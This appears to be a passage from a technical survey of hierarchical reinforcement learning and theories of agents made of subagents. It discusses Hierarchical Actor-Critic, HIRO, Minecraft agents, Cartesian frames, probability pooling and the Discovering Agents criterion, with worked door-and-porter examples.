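2. That subgoal becomes the goal of the next level down, which chooses a subgoal of its own. This continues to the lowest level, which chooses primitive actions.
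3. Each level has at most *H* attempts to reach its goal. When it succeeds or runs out of attempts, the level above chooses again from whatever state the agent is in.

With three levels and *H* = 5, one choice at the top can cover 25 primitive actions. The agent can complete a 125-step task, and no level has to learn a sequence of more than five choices.

To the top level, everything beneath it is part of the environment. Levy and colleagues write the transition function of level *i*, which gives the chance of each next state, as

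$$T_{i \mid \Pi_{i-1}}$$

where Π with the subscript *i* − 1 stands for all the policies below level *i*. The function changes whenever one of those policies does. It would stay the same if the lower policies were already the best possible ones, so Levy and colleagues train each level as if they were.

The agent doesn't have those ideal policies, but it can use the fact that an ideal lower level would reach any subgoal within its range. Suppose a robot is trying to reach a flag. From state *s*₀ the top level chooses the subgoal *g*₀, but after five primitive actions the robot is in *s*₁ instead. The agent then stores a record in which the top level chose *s*₁ and the robot reached it. An ideal lower level would have produced the same record if the top level had chosen *s*₁, so the record stays valid however much the real lower level improves. Levy and colleagues call this record a *hindsight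 action transition*.

The reward in the record can't depend on the route, because a clumsy policy chose it. The reward is therefore −1 if the robot has not reached the flag and 0 if it has, which teaches the top level to use as few subgoals as possible.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to get from square 1 to square 5 of a corridor and happens to move right every time. After one run, a flat agent has learned only to move right from square 4, because only that move led directly to the reward. It needs four runs to learn the whole route. A two-level agent whose subgoals are at most two squares away learns from its first run that square 5 is a good subgoal from square 3, and it finishes learning during the second run.

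The two-level agent in this example also uses Hindsight Experience Replay at both levels, while the flat agent does not use it at all. When an agent with this technique misses its goal, it also stores a copy of its experience with the goal replaced by a state it did reach, so every run gives it some examples of success. The technique is older than Levy and colleagues' method and works without a hierarchy.

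Distant subgoals remain a problem. The robot can't reach the flag from far away in five steps, so no hindsight record includes the top level choosing it from there. The agent's value estimate for that choice is then mostly a guess, and if that guess is too high, the top level will keep choosing the flag. Levy and colleagues therefore have the agent test some subgoals by following its lower-level policies without exploratory noise. If it misses the subgoal, the higher level receives a penalty of −*H*. Subgoals out of range end up with low values. A subgoal that the lower level can't reach yet, but could learn to reach, gets a mixture of the penalty and the higher hindsight value. The hindsight value has more weight because the agent stores hindsight records after every attempt and penalties only after failed tests.

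The method is weak when results depend on luck, because it treats whatever happened as something the lower level could have done on purpose. Suppose each subgoal allows one push, which can open the stiff door with a probability of at most 0.4. If the door opens, the method records that the agent chose the next room and got there; if it stays shut, the method records that the agent chose to stay where it was. Based on these records alone, choosing the next room always succeeds in one push, so pushing appears to be worth 8, when it is really worth 5.65 and the detour is better. The penalties from tests lower the estimate, but not necessarily by enough. The method therefore suits tasks in which the agent fails because it lacks a skill it can learn.

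In the experiments, three-level agents outperformed two-level agents, and two-level agents outperformed flat ones, on every task. The tasks included grid mazes, a simulated robot arm and a simulated four-legged robot. The flat agents also used Hindsight Experience Replay, so that technique can't explain the difference.

### Feudal learning and HIRO

Workers in feudal reinforcement learning earn rewards by reaching subgoals, so a worker's task stays the same if the manager changes its plans. But the manager's task is still non-stationary, because the results of its orders change as the workers' skill changes.

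HIRO, a two-level method from 2018, also rewards its lower level for approaching subgoals, but it corrects old records differently from Hierarchical Actor-Critic. Suppose a worker used to cover 60 per cent of any distance the manager ordered, and now covers 80 per cent. In an old record, the manager ordered 5 metres and the worker moved 3 metres. HIRO searches for the order most likely to produce the recorded movements now, which is about 3.75 metres. Hierarchical Actor-Critic changes the order to 3 metres, which is what a perfect worker would have needed.

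HIRO thus estimates what an order is worth given the worker's current skill. Levy and colleagues object that the manager may not learn anything useful until the worker's policy has settled. At the door, HIRO's approach would value pushing at 5.65 while *p* is 0.4, so the agent would take the detour and get no practice at pushing. An agent that expected *p* to reach 0.8 would push and could improve, but if *p* never rose, it would lose 0.55 on every trip.

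Hierarchical Actor-Critic did much better than HIRO on three simulated tasks. The result doesn't show that its way of correcting records is better, because HIRO also lacked Hindsight Experience Replay.

Researchers have since tried other remedies. *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2021 method that gives each subgoal a fixed amount of time. Other methods learn the lower level's options from existing recordings or build them with pretrained models. The survey by Klissarov and colleagues covers these, as well as methods that rely on the agent's own experience. If the lower level is already competent, a designer can stop training it before the higher level starts to learn.

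### Which options to learn

Hierarchical Actor-Critic treats every state as a possible subgoal. Other methods look for a small set of useful options, a problem that Klissarov and colleagues call option discovery. The number of possible options is enormous. In a building of 100 squares with four moves on each, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, policies that always make the same move on a given square. Each could also have many different rules for starting and stopping.

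Researchers can narrow the search by giving each option its own reward, such as one for reaching a doorway, and deriving the option's policy from that reward. They can also fix the starting or stopping rule in advance. Another method is to train a single network that takes a label or a goal as an extra input, so that what it learns about one option carries over to similar ones.

Learning options still requires a criterion for which ones are good. If only speed on the present task matters, the best set contains a single option that performs the whole task, but that option may be useless for the next one. A set of options that all lead to different places helps an agent explore, though in a large building many of those places will be corners where it has no reason to go. Options chosen to reproduce recorded behaviour well may leave out skills that the people or robots in the recordings rarely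 needed. An older approach looks for bottlenecks, which are states that successful runs often pass through. In the four-room building it would find the doorways, but options that lead to doorways are not enough when the goal is in the middle of a room.

Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what makes a hierarchy good. They describe a trade-off among the reward an agent eventually achieves, the experience it needs and the computation it uses. A set of options that suits an agent with little experience may be a poor one for an agent with little computing power. The benefit of options also depends on how well they fit the tasks, and a badly chosen set can make learning slower than having none.

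The number of tasks matters too. Suppose an agent spends 50,000 steps discovering options that save it 2,000 steps on each task. It saves steps overall only if it faces more than 25 tasks. The best set of options therefore depends on which tasks the agent will face and what resources it has.

### Why hierarchy helps

A hierarchical agent may learn faster than a flat one for reasons other than its levels. Nachum and colleagues attributed most of the advantage to exploration, based on experiments in which a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate mazes and push blocks. HIRO and a version of it with hindsight did well on these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress.

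Nachum and colleagues tested two features of higher-level actions. These actions last for several steps, and their content, such as "move two metres to the left", is more meaningful than the torques on a robot's joints. Either feature might help the agent explore or learn from the experience it already has.

They first separated two intervals that are normally both 10 steps. One is how long the agent keeps a subgoal while gathering experience, and the other is how many steps each higher-level record covers during training. The training interval had to be longer than one step, but beyond that its length made no clear difference. Keeping a subgoal for longer helped somewhat on three of the four tasks. Yet an agent that picked a new subgoal at every step still often did better than the flat agents, so duration alone couldn't explain the hierarchical agents' advantage.

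In the most informative experiment, a flat "shadow" agent learned alongside a hierarchical one, taking 70 per cent of its training data from its own experience and 30 per cent from the hierarchical agent's. The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, even though it learned only about joint torques. This is evidence against the idea that the benefit of hierarchy lies in having better actions to learn about. To do this well, the shadow agent had to add up the rewards over three steps before estimating the value of what followed. An ordinary flat agent with the same adjustment still failed, so the shadow agent also needed the hierarchical agent's experience.

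Nachum and colleagues then replaced the hierarchy with two simpler ways of exploring. In one, the agent switched at random between a policy that pursued the task and a policy that headed for randomly chosen places. In the other, it switched between five policies that all pursued the task. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks.

These replacements still had some structure, since each had several policies that took turns controlling the robot for a while, and performance dropped when the policies shared one network. The experiments therefore show that the agents didn't need a higher level that learned to direct the lower one, but not that a single policy would have done as well. Nachum and colleagues also tested only hierarchies with fixed intervals, and didn't test whether skills learned on one task help with another, which is one of the main reasons for wanting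 options.

In 2008, Jong and others had reached a similar result on small grid worlds. They also found that exploration was a key benefit, but only when designers built a lot of task knowledge into the options. Most of the remaining advantage came from reusing stored experience, which a flat agent can do equally well. However, Zhou and Kao's experiments with recorded data showed a large advantage for hierarchy in agents that did no exploring.

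### Action levels in language-model agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent built on a language model can also send messages, call tools such as a search engine, or invoke skills that take many tool calls. All of these consist at least partly of tokens, so the designer has to decide which of them to treat as the agent's actions.

*OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several hierarchical agents on more than 800 tasks in the video game Minecraft. In these agents, a model with seven billion parameters used the screen image to choose an abstract action, which a smaller policy turned into key presses and mouse movements. The paper compared them with a model that generated the key presses and mouse movements itself. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

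| What the large model chooses | Example | Moving and gathering | Menus and crafting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill | "Chop down trees" | 11.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| An action on a point on the screen | Mine the log at this position | 37.1 | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| A movement | "Go forward, turn left" | 27.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| A code learned from recordings | No verbal equivalent | 24.4 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Key presses and mouse movements | Hold down the "W" key | 27.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |

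No level was best at everything. Movements were useless for crafting because they can't specify an item in a menu. Success rates also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The agent that chose skills did worst at moving and gathering overall, but it chopped down trees in 95 per cent of its attempts, more than any other hierarchical agent. The agent that chose movements was best at killing sheep, with a success rate of nearly 100 per cent.

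Each hierarchical agent's score depends on both its action level and its lower-level policy, which earlier researchers had designed and which was trained separately. Skills may have scored badly because they are the wrong level for Minecraft, or because the policy that carried them out was weak. Similarly, pushing the stiff door may look like a bad choice only because the agent hasn't learned to push.

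Wang and colleagues also used examples at several levels to train a single model to write an abstract action and then the key presses that carry it out. They report that it generally did better than models trained at one level. When it wrote key presses directly, it succeeded in 32.5 per cent of crafting tasks and 31.9 per cent of combat tasks. But when it used movements, it scored 24.8 per cent on moving and gathering tasks, compared with 31.2 per cent for the model trained only on movements. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the paper gives inconsistent results for the specialised models. The model that chose points on the screen has a combat success rate of 27.4 per cent in one comparison and 14.8 per cent in another.

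If the best level depends on the task, an agent might learn to choose the level as well. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such agent, CrossHA, which learned from rewards on 30 Minecraft tasks. Its policy includes the choice of level. Earlier agents could also switch levels, but their training didn't specifically reward them for switching well.

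Dong and colleagues built a much smaller hierarchical agent for controlling a desktop computer. It has 15 million parameters and is not a language model. A manager chooses between pressing a key, pressing a combination of keys, using the mouse, and a group of special actions such as waiting or stopping. A lower-level policy then picks the specific action. Together they can choose from 822 actions, 648 of which involve the mouse. With one learning algorithm, the hierarchy raised the agent's reward from 59.5 to 89.5 per cent of the maximum. With two other algorithms, it raised the reward from 54.4 to 65.6 per cent and from 44.2 to 49.0 per cent.

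These gains come more from dividing up a large choice than from actions that extend over time, because the agent picks both the category and the specific action at each step. The manager also earns a reward whenever its category matches the next one in a correct sequence. This gives it a steady target while the lower level is still learning, but someone must first write down the correct sequence. The experiments used placeholder images instead of real screenshots, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how well the agent handles new tasks. They report two different success rates for the longer tasks, 58.8 and 72.2 per cent. The results are therefore better evidence that hierarchy can help a small agent learn than that the agent could run a real computer.

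### Abstract actions inside a sequence model

Designers chose the levels in most of these systems. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts one action at a time already represents longer actions internally. They trained models from scratch on recordings of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a certain order. The agents either moved on a grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The models learned to predict the expert's next action, although the recordings didn't include the expert's destination.

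On the grid, a simple classifier could nevertheless predict the expert's current destination from the model's internal activations. This shows that the information was present, but not that it could be used to control the model, so Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small adjustment to the activations for each destination. When they applied the adjustment for blue, the model headed for the blue location and produced the individual movements itself. By applying the adjustments in new orders, they got the models to complete longer routes than any in the training data.

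They then added a second network, the metacontroller, which had to discover such adjustments without knowing the destinations. It represents each adjustment by a code *z*, and at every step it mixes the previous code with a newly proposed one, *z̃*:

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

The old code stays in force while β is near 0, and the new code replaces it when β is near 1, so β serves as an option's stopping rule. β stayed near these two values even though the training didn't explicitly require it to, and it rose to 1 almost exactly when the expert changed destination.

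Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether these abstract actions help with tasks that give only one reward, at the end of a complete route. An agent that sampled one primitive action at a time from the trained model succeeded about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore had almost no rewards to learn from, and it did not learn the tasks within a million episodes. In the alternative, a higher-level policy chose codes, and the original model was part of its environment, like the lower levels in Hierarchical Actor-Critic. This agent learned to complete the routes in most attempts.

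An agent that had to choose a new code at every step also started with a relatively high success rate, so it was exploring well enough to earn rewards, but this was not enough for it to learn the tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that hierarchy helps because an agent that makes fewer, longer choices can more easily tell which of them led to the reward. However, the tasks consisted of exactly the kind of subgoals that the metacontroller found, and they caution that their set-up was controlled. They have not shown that the method works for large language models.

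The method also depended on keeping the original model fixed. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained it together with the metacontroller, the metacontroller usually settled on one code at the start and never switched. Reinforcement learning with the resulting codes had a success rate close to zero. They conclude that learning to predict actions first gives the model an internal representation that matches the abstract actions, and that joint training loses this match. Keeping the model fixed also avoids non-stationarity, because each code keeps the same effect while the higher level learns. But the lower level can't improve. If the fixed model had learned to open the stiff door only 40 per cent of the time, the higher level could learn to take the detour, but more practice wouldn't make pushing the better choice.

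## Agents made of agents

A lower level that only carries out orders may fail because it lacks skill or received the wrong subtask. One with goals of its own may also do the job differently because that serves those goals better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) informally surveys obstacles to formalising good reasoning in agents that are part of the world they act on. One obstacle is that such agents consist of parts that can work at cross purposes.

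Suppose the agent at the door can ask a porter to open it. As before, each step brings a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.9, being in the next room is worth 10 and the detour is worth 6.2. The porter can shoulder the door open, which takes one step, or fetch a key, which takes three. For the agent, shouldering is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the key is worth −2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58. The porter receives −1 for each step of work and another −1 for straining his shoulder, so his total is −2 if he shoulders the door and −3 if he fetches the key. He therefore shoulders the door, and the agent should ask him because that is worth 8 to it, compared with 6.2 for the detour.

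Then the door swells in wet weather. It still opens at the first blow, but the strain now adds a penalty of 4 for the porter. This brings his total penalty for shouldering the door to 5, so he fetches the key instead. Either method would serve the agent exactly as well as before, but the porter's switch to the key lowers the value of asking him to 4.58, so the agent should take the detour. A motor routine that did not account for strain on the shoulder would have kept shouldering the door.

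You can predict what a fixed routine will achieve in new conditions by running the same policy in the new environment, but to predict what the porter will achieve, you have to work out his new policy from what he wants and believes. The agent can also change the porter's policy, for example by offering him a tip worth more than 2 for shouldering the door. As long as nothing changes, though, the agent can treat the porter as an ordinary option with a known reward and chance of success.

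Subtasks in hierarchical reinforcement learning fall in between. Their rewards may conflict with the overall reward, but a designer or a higher level chose those rewards.

### What a theory of hierarchical agency needs

Kulveit wants a mathematical theory of agents composed of agents, which he hopes would do for layered agency what game theory did for cooperation and conflict. He sets three requirements:

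- *The same type of object at every level.* A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails, because a contract is not an agent.
- *Enough expressive power for real cases.* These include conflicts between levels and cases where the larger agent gains agency at the expense of its parts.
- *Objects that represent intentions.* They have to be agents in some sense, rather than just sets of moves.

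He also wants the levels to be able to hold different beliefs and to have goals about one another. For example, a corporation may want its employees to be more loyal. The larger agent can be less powerful than the agents that make it up, as in a student tea society, where most members can do far more than the society can.

Policy hierarchies meet the first requirement because every level contains policies, and even a primitive action counts as one. They do less well on the second. Only one policy runs at each level at a time, whereas the departments of a corporation all work at once. One level may leave out facts that another uses, but the two can't hold conflicting beliefs because both draw on the same state. A lower level also can't refuse a task or bargain over it. Policy hierarchies fail the third requirement because a policy specifies what to do but not why. Someone who wants to be in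 the next room and someone who wants exercise could both follow the policy "Push until the door opens".

Kulveit's essay is an edited conversation with the language model Claude. When he asked for candidate theories, Claude's list included nested MDPs, with the caveat that they deal more with actions and policies than with beliefs and goals. Kulveit himself mentions active inference, a theory that describes both perception and action as changes in an agent's beliefs. He likes it because it expresses everything as roughly one type of object, and because some versions let control and prediction run both up and down the levels.

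Richard Ngo, who works on related theories, dislikes the word "hierarchical". He objects that a theory with three layers that do three different things is hierarchical even though it doesn't describe every scale in the same way. In the delivery robot, for example, the top layer keeps a list of places and the middle layer steers. Ngo prefers "coalitional" because coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as a group of allied countries divides into countries and then into provinces. The dispute is mostly about terminology, but it shows that having levels is not enough to meet Kulveit's first requirement.

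### Cartesian frames

The best-developed attempt at a theory of subagents starts from choices rather than from beliefs or goals. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds as a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot)$$

where *A* is the set of things the agent can choose, *E* is the set of environments it may face, and the dot is a function that gives a world in *W* for each pair of a choice and an environment. They call the frames Cartesian because each one separates the agent completely from its environment. The same situation can have many frames. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents this as the main advantage over traditional models, which assume one way of dividing up the world and don't allow for switching to another.

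One can write a frame as a table with a row for each choice and a column for each environment. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver picks a road without knowing the weather. Each number in the table stands for a world and shows how much she likes that world.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

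Each row is an act in Savage's sense, since it gives an outcome for each state.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat identical rows as one choice and merge identical columns in the same way. Which rows and columns are identical depends on how much detail the worlds contain. In another of their examples, a person can ask for chocolate or not, and the kitchen has either an orange or an apple, with or without chocolate. If the worlds specify the snack, there are four different columns. If they specify only how much the person enjoys it, and she likes both fruits equally, each orange column merges with the matching apple column, leaving two.

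Realisations can be treated the same way. Opening a door with the left hand and opening it with the right are two rows if the worlds include which hand was used. If the worlds include only whether the door opened, the two become one row, provided both hands succeed in exactly the same environments.

### Subagents as players in a game

Garrabrant and colleagues give several equivalent definitions of a subagent. The "currying" definition, named after a standard way of rewriting functions that take several inputs, is the easiest to interpret. Under this definition, a subagent plays a game whose outcome is the larger agent's choice.

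Let *D* be the larger agent's frame, with choices *B*, environments *F* and the function ⋆. A second frame, *Z*, describes the game. The subagent makes a choice *a*, everyone else involved makes a choice *x*, and the result *a* ⋄ *x* is one of the larger agent's choices in *B*. That choice then meets the environment *f*. From the subagent's point of view, both *x* and *f* belong to the environment, so its own frame has the function

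$$a \bullet (x, f) = (a \diamond x) \star f$$

A frame *C* is a subagent of *D* if some game *Z* produces *C* in this way, once any duplicate rows and columns are merged. For a footballer, *a* is what she does, *x* is what her teammates do, and *f* covers the other team and the pitch. *a* and *x* determine how the team plays, which combines with *f* to determine the result.

One of Garrabrant's examples has two worlds, one with cake and one with pie. Alice and Bob form a team that gets whichever it picks, so the team's frame has two rows, "cake" and "pie", and a single column. Alice, who leads the team, can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob, so her own frame has three rows. It has two columns because Bob's choice is part of her environment.

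| Alice's choice | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Cake | Cake |
| Pie | Pie | Pie |
| Leave it to Bob | Cake | Pie |

This table is also the game *Z*, because each entry is a choice the team could make. If Alice leaves the choice to Bob and Bob would pick pie, the team chooses pie, and the resulting world is the one with pie. Alice is therefore a subagent of the team.

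Now suppose Alice commits never to leave the decision to Bob. This deletes the last row. The two columns are then identical, so they merge, leaving a table with one column and the rows "cake" and "pie". Alice after the commitment is a subagent of Alice before it. The game in this case has only one column, since nobody else takes part, and its outcomes are the choices Alice has left.

Team membership and precommitment are thus both cases of the subagent relation. Garrabrant and colleagues call a precommitted agent, such as the driver who has ruled out the country road, an *additive* subagent, because adding choices back restores the original agent. They call a team member a *multiplicative* subagent, because the members' choices combine to make the team's choice, and every choice the team has is a possible outcome of the game. They prove that every other subagent relation combines the two.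 The larger agent first commits to fewer choices, and the subagent is then a member of the committed team.

In this example, Alice's frame after the commitment is identical to the team's frame, so Alice and the team are each a subagent of the other. This makes sense because Alice can already secure cake or pie by herself, and Bob adds nothing to what she can bring about. A "subagent" in this theory is therefore not always a smaller part of something.

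The additive relation also covers interruption. If the rows are whole policies, an agent that must finish every option has only some of the rows available to an agent that may interrupt its options, so the first is an additive subagent of the second.

### What the frames leave out

Cartesian frames meet Kulveit's first requirement, because the team, Alice and Bob all have frames. But the frames don't include probabilities. The driver's table doesn't show whether she should take the seaside road or the country road, since that depends on the weather forecast. With no chance of rain, the seaside road would be better only if sun was more likely than cloud. Garrabrant and colleagues say that adding a probability measure over environments would be useful, because one could then express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

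Garrabrant and colleagues think goals would be easier to add, and the numbers in the driver's table already serve as goals of a kind. But the basic definition contains only choices and worlds. In the table for the agent at the door, the porter appears as two columns, one in which he would shoulder the door and one in which he would fetch the key. The table can't represent his dislike of strain, so one can't use it to predict that wet weather will change which of the two he would do. Garrabrant and colleagues hope the theory will help with questions such as whether a group's values match those of its members, but it would first need a way to represent values.

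The frames also don't describe how an agent decides, so Alice's choice appears only as one of three rows. When she and Bob discuss it, each is part of the other's environment. If we treat them as a single agent, their conversation becomes that agent's deliberation, but the team's frame includes only the result. Kulveit considers the theory a good attempt in roughly the right direction, though its objects suit actions better than beliefs, goals or intentions.

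### Ascribing intent to a group

A comment under Kulveit's essay sketches a small model that adds beliefs and goals. An agent makes a decision *d*, and a known process *G* produces an outcome *o* that depends on *d* and on the state of the world *w*. One can ascribe intent to the decision *d\** if it is the only decision that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \zeta(d),\; o \sim G(d,w)}\,[\,u(o)\,]$$

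for some utility function *u* and some belief ζ. The belief may depend on the decision, so that ζ(*d*) gives the probability of each state of the world if the agent decides on *d*. For a group, *d* is the combination of its members' decisions, and *w* includes the decisions of everyone outside the group.

In the commenter's example, two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and the outcome is the resulting pair of sides. If both choose the toss, one can ascribe intent to each of them separately, as if they were playing matching pennies, a game in which the first player wants the sides to match and the second wants them to differ. If the first player expects the second to predict and counter any definite choice, she expects no chance of a match from choosing heads or tails. Tossing the coin gives her a chance of one half, so it is her only best decision. Similar reasoning applies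 to the second player.

But one can't ascribe intent to the two agents as a group. Their coin tosses produce each of the four possible outcomes with probability 1/4. Whatever utilities the group assigned to those outcomes, the expected utility of tossing both coins would be their average, so the group could always do at least as well by choosing the best outcome outright. If the agents had instead chosen heads and tails outright, one could ascribe collective intent to them, because a group that wanted exactly that outcome could not have made a better decision.

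The model shows that parts may have intentions when the whole has none, and that a group's decision can be poor for every possible goal of the group even though each member's decision is reasonable. However, the test for collective intent is too easy to pass, because two strangers who happen to choose heads and tails pass it.

*planning for collective agency* contains a more realistic case. Some commuters pile into a lift, each acting only for himself. In a second version, a criminal's accomplices pile in exactly as the commuters did, but by agreement, to put the lift out of order during a robbery. Only the accomplices act collectively. A model that includes only people's decisions and their consequences must yield the same answer for both versions. The commenter calls the model extremely simplistic and thinks a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

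### Combining agents by pooling

Philosophers have also asked when a group is an agent. According to Champagne's (2012) review of Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit hold that only some groups qualify, depending in large part on how the members' attitudes and actions combine.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study one precise way of combining agents. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what it expects and what it favours. A group of agents is again a probability distribution, so the theory uses one type of object throughout. They compare two ways of forming the group's distribution *P* from the members' distributions *P*ᵢ, with weights βᵢ that add up to 1:

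$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P_{\log}(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

*Linear pooling* averages the members' probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of those probabilities, converts the averages back to probabilities, and rescales them to add up to 1. If one member considers an outcome almost impossible, it keeps a low probability in a logarithmic pool even if the others favour it.

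An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because language models learn by maximising the log probability of their training text. A member gains from joining if its average welfare is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i] > 0$$

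With only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't both gain from pooling. Suppose the outcomes are cake and pie. The pooled probability of cake lies between Alice's and Bob's. If both favour cake, the one who favours it more loses, because the pooled probability of cake is lower than that agent's own. If Alice favours cake and Bob favours pie, both lose. An indifferent agent neither gains nor loses, but pooling with it makes the other agent's favourite less likely.

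With three or more outcomes, all members can gain. Add ice cream, which both Alice and Bob like best, and give them equal weights.

| | Ice cream | Cake | Pie | Alice's average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| Bob alone | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | |
| Linear pool | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | −0.318 |

Bob's figures mirror Alice's, so both gain 0.04 from logarithmic pooling. Each nearly rules out the other's second choice, so pooling shifts probability from those desserts mainly to the one they both prefer.

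Under linear pooling, by contrast, some member must lose unless all the distributions are the same. Two inequalities show why:

$$\sum_i \beta_i\, \mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\log P] \;\le\; \sum_i \beta_i\, \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

The first holds because an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The second holds because a mixture of distributions is at least as uncertain as its components are on average. So the members' weighted average welfare can't rise. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to picking one member at random as dictator, which is bad for anyone whose preferences differ sharply from the dictator's.

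Lee and colleagues prove that for any number of agents there are sets whose members can't all gain even from logarithmic pooling, whatever positive weights one uses. They also show that dividing an agent into near-copies of itself can't make every copy better off.

### Subagents within subagents

Logarithmic pooling can be nested. If Alice's distribution is itself a pool of the distributions of several drives, one can replace her with those drives, divide her weight among them in proportion to their weights in her pool, and get the same distribution for the group. Kulveit's first requirement is for this kind of nesting.

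But Alice can gain from joining Bob while one of her parts loses. Suppose she consists of two equally weighted drives. One is a craving for cake, which assigns probabilities of 0.1 to ice cream, 0.8 to cake and 0.1 to pie. The other assigns ice cream a probability of nearly 0.999. Their logarithmic pool is Alice's distribution from the table. Alice gains 0.04 by joining Bob. The craving's average welfare is −0.64 under its own distribution, −2.12 under Alice's and −2.24 under the group's. Most of its loss therefore comes from being part of Alice, but joining Bob adds to it. The theory can describe such a conflict between levels, which was part of Kulveit's second requirement.

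The theory doesn't show which parts an agent really has. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution can be factored into any number of different components, so Alice could equally consist of three drives or thirty. Requiring every component to gain would rule out many of these divisions, but could still leave more than one. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the components may not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

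The theory also makes it hard to separate beliefs from wishes. Lee and colleagues define an agent's beliefs and its welfare separately, but in their main results they derive welfare from beliefs. Someone who expects the door to jam, and doesn't want it to, would then count as favouring a jam. That may be acceptable for a system that brings about what it predicts, as agents do in active inference, but it is less convincing for the porter, who can expect rain without hoping for it. The model also describes agents at a single time step, so it doesn't cover actions that unfold over time.

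### Which levels are agents?

So far, we have assumed that Alice, Bob and the drives are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

To make the test precise, they give every variable in a causal model a second variable that sets how the first depends on its causes. They call this a mechanism variable, but it is called a rule here to avoid confusion with the mechanisms that carry out actions. Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 +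 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If somebody changes the rule for the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, and the mouse learns of this, it switches to going left, so its rule for choosing a direction responds to the rule for the cheese.

Two further checks sort the variables. The mouse's direction counts as a decision only if the mouse's rule for choosing it stops responding once direction no longer affects anything, since the mouse then has no reason to prefer either side. The cheese counts as something the mouse values for its own sake if the mouse still responds when getting cheese has no further effects. The mouse's position on the ice fails this second check, because the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

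A fixed motor routine fails the test. If someone rehangs the door so that it has to be pulled, the routine "push until the door opens" will keep pushing. The routine responds to events, since it stops when the door opens, but it doesn't respond to a change in what pushing achieves. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat also fails, because it would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room.

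They add that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that created it. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. A learned policy that no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the training process that produces it is. By this standard, the lower levels in Hierarchical Actor-Critic belong to an agent while they are still learning, but once frozen they are generally not agents on their own, like the thermostat without its design process.

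The porter passes the test, because he switched to the key when the wet door made shouldering more painful. We can also learn what he cares about by asking whether he would have switched even with a guarantee that the strain would never cost him a day's wages. If so, he minds the strain itself, and if not, he minds only the lost pay.

Adapting doesn't show that a subordinate has ends of its own, because a perfectly loyal porter who cared only about getting his employer into the next room would adapt too. But the procedure also assigns decisions to the same agent when they respond to the same valued outcome, so the loyal porter and his employer would be one agent, while the porter who protects his shoulder would be a separate one. It also distinguishes the commuters from the accomplices, because if the robbery moved to another building, all the accomplices would stay out of the lift but the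 commuters would still get in.

These verdicts rest on strong assumptions. The system has to know about the change, so a porter might fail the test only because nobody mentioned the wet door. We also have to specify what setting each variable means, which is difficult when different ways of setting it have different effects. In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey observes that the criterion works well when the variables are already divided into ordinary ones and those that set the rules, but brains and corporations don't come with such a division.

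The number of agents also depends on how much detail the model includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning system with two parts: a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that picks the action with the highest predicted reward. In the detailed model these are two agents, because the critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor aims for a high predicted reward. The actor responds to a change in the environment only through the critic's predictions. A coarser model that leaves out those predictions contains a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

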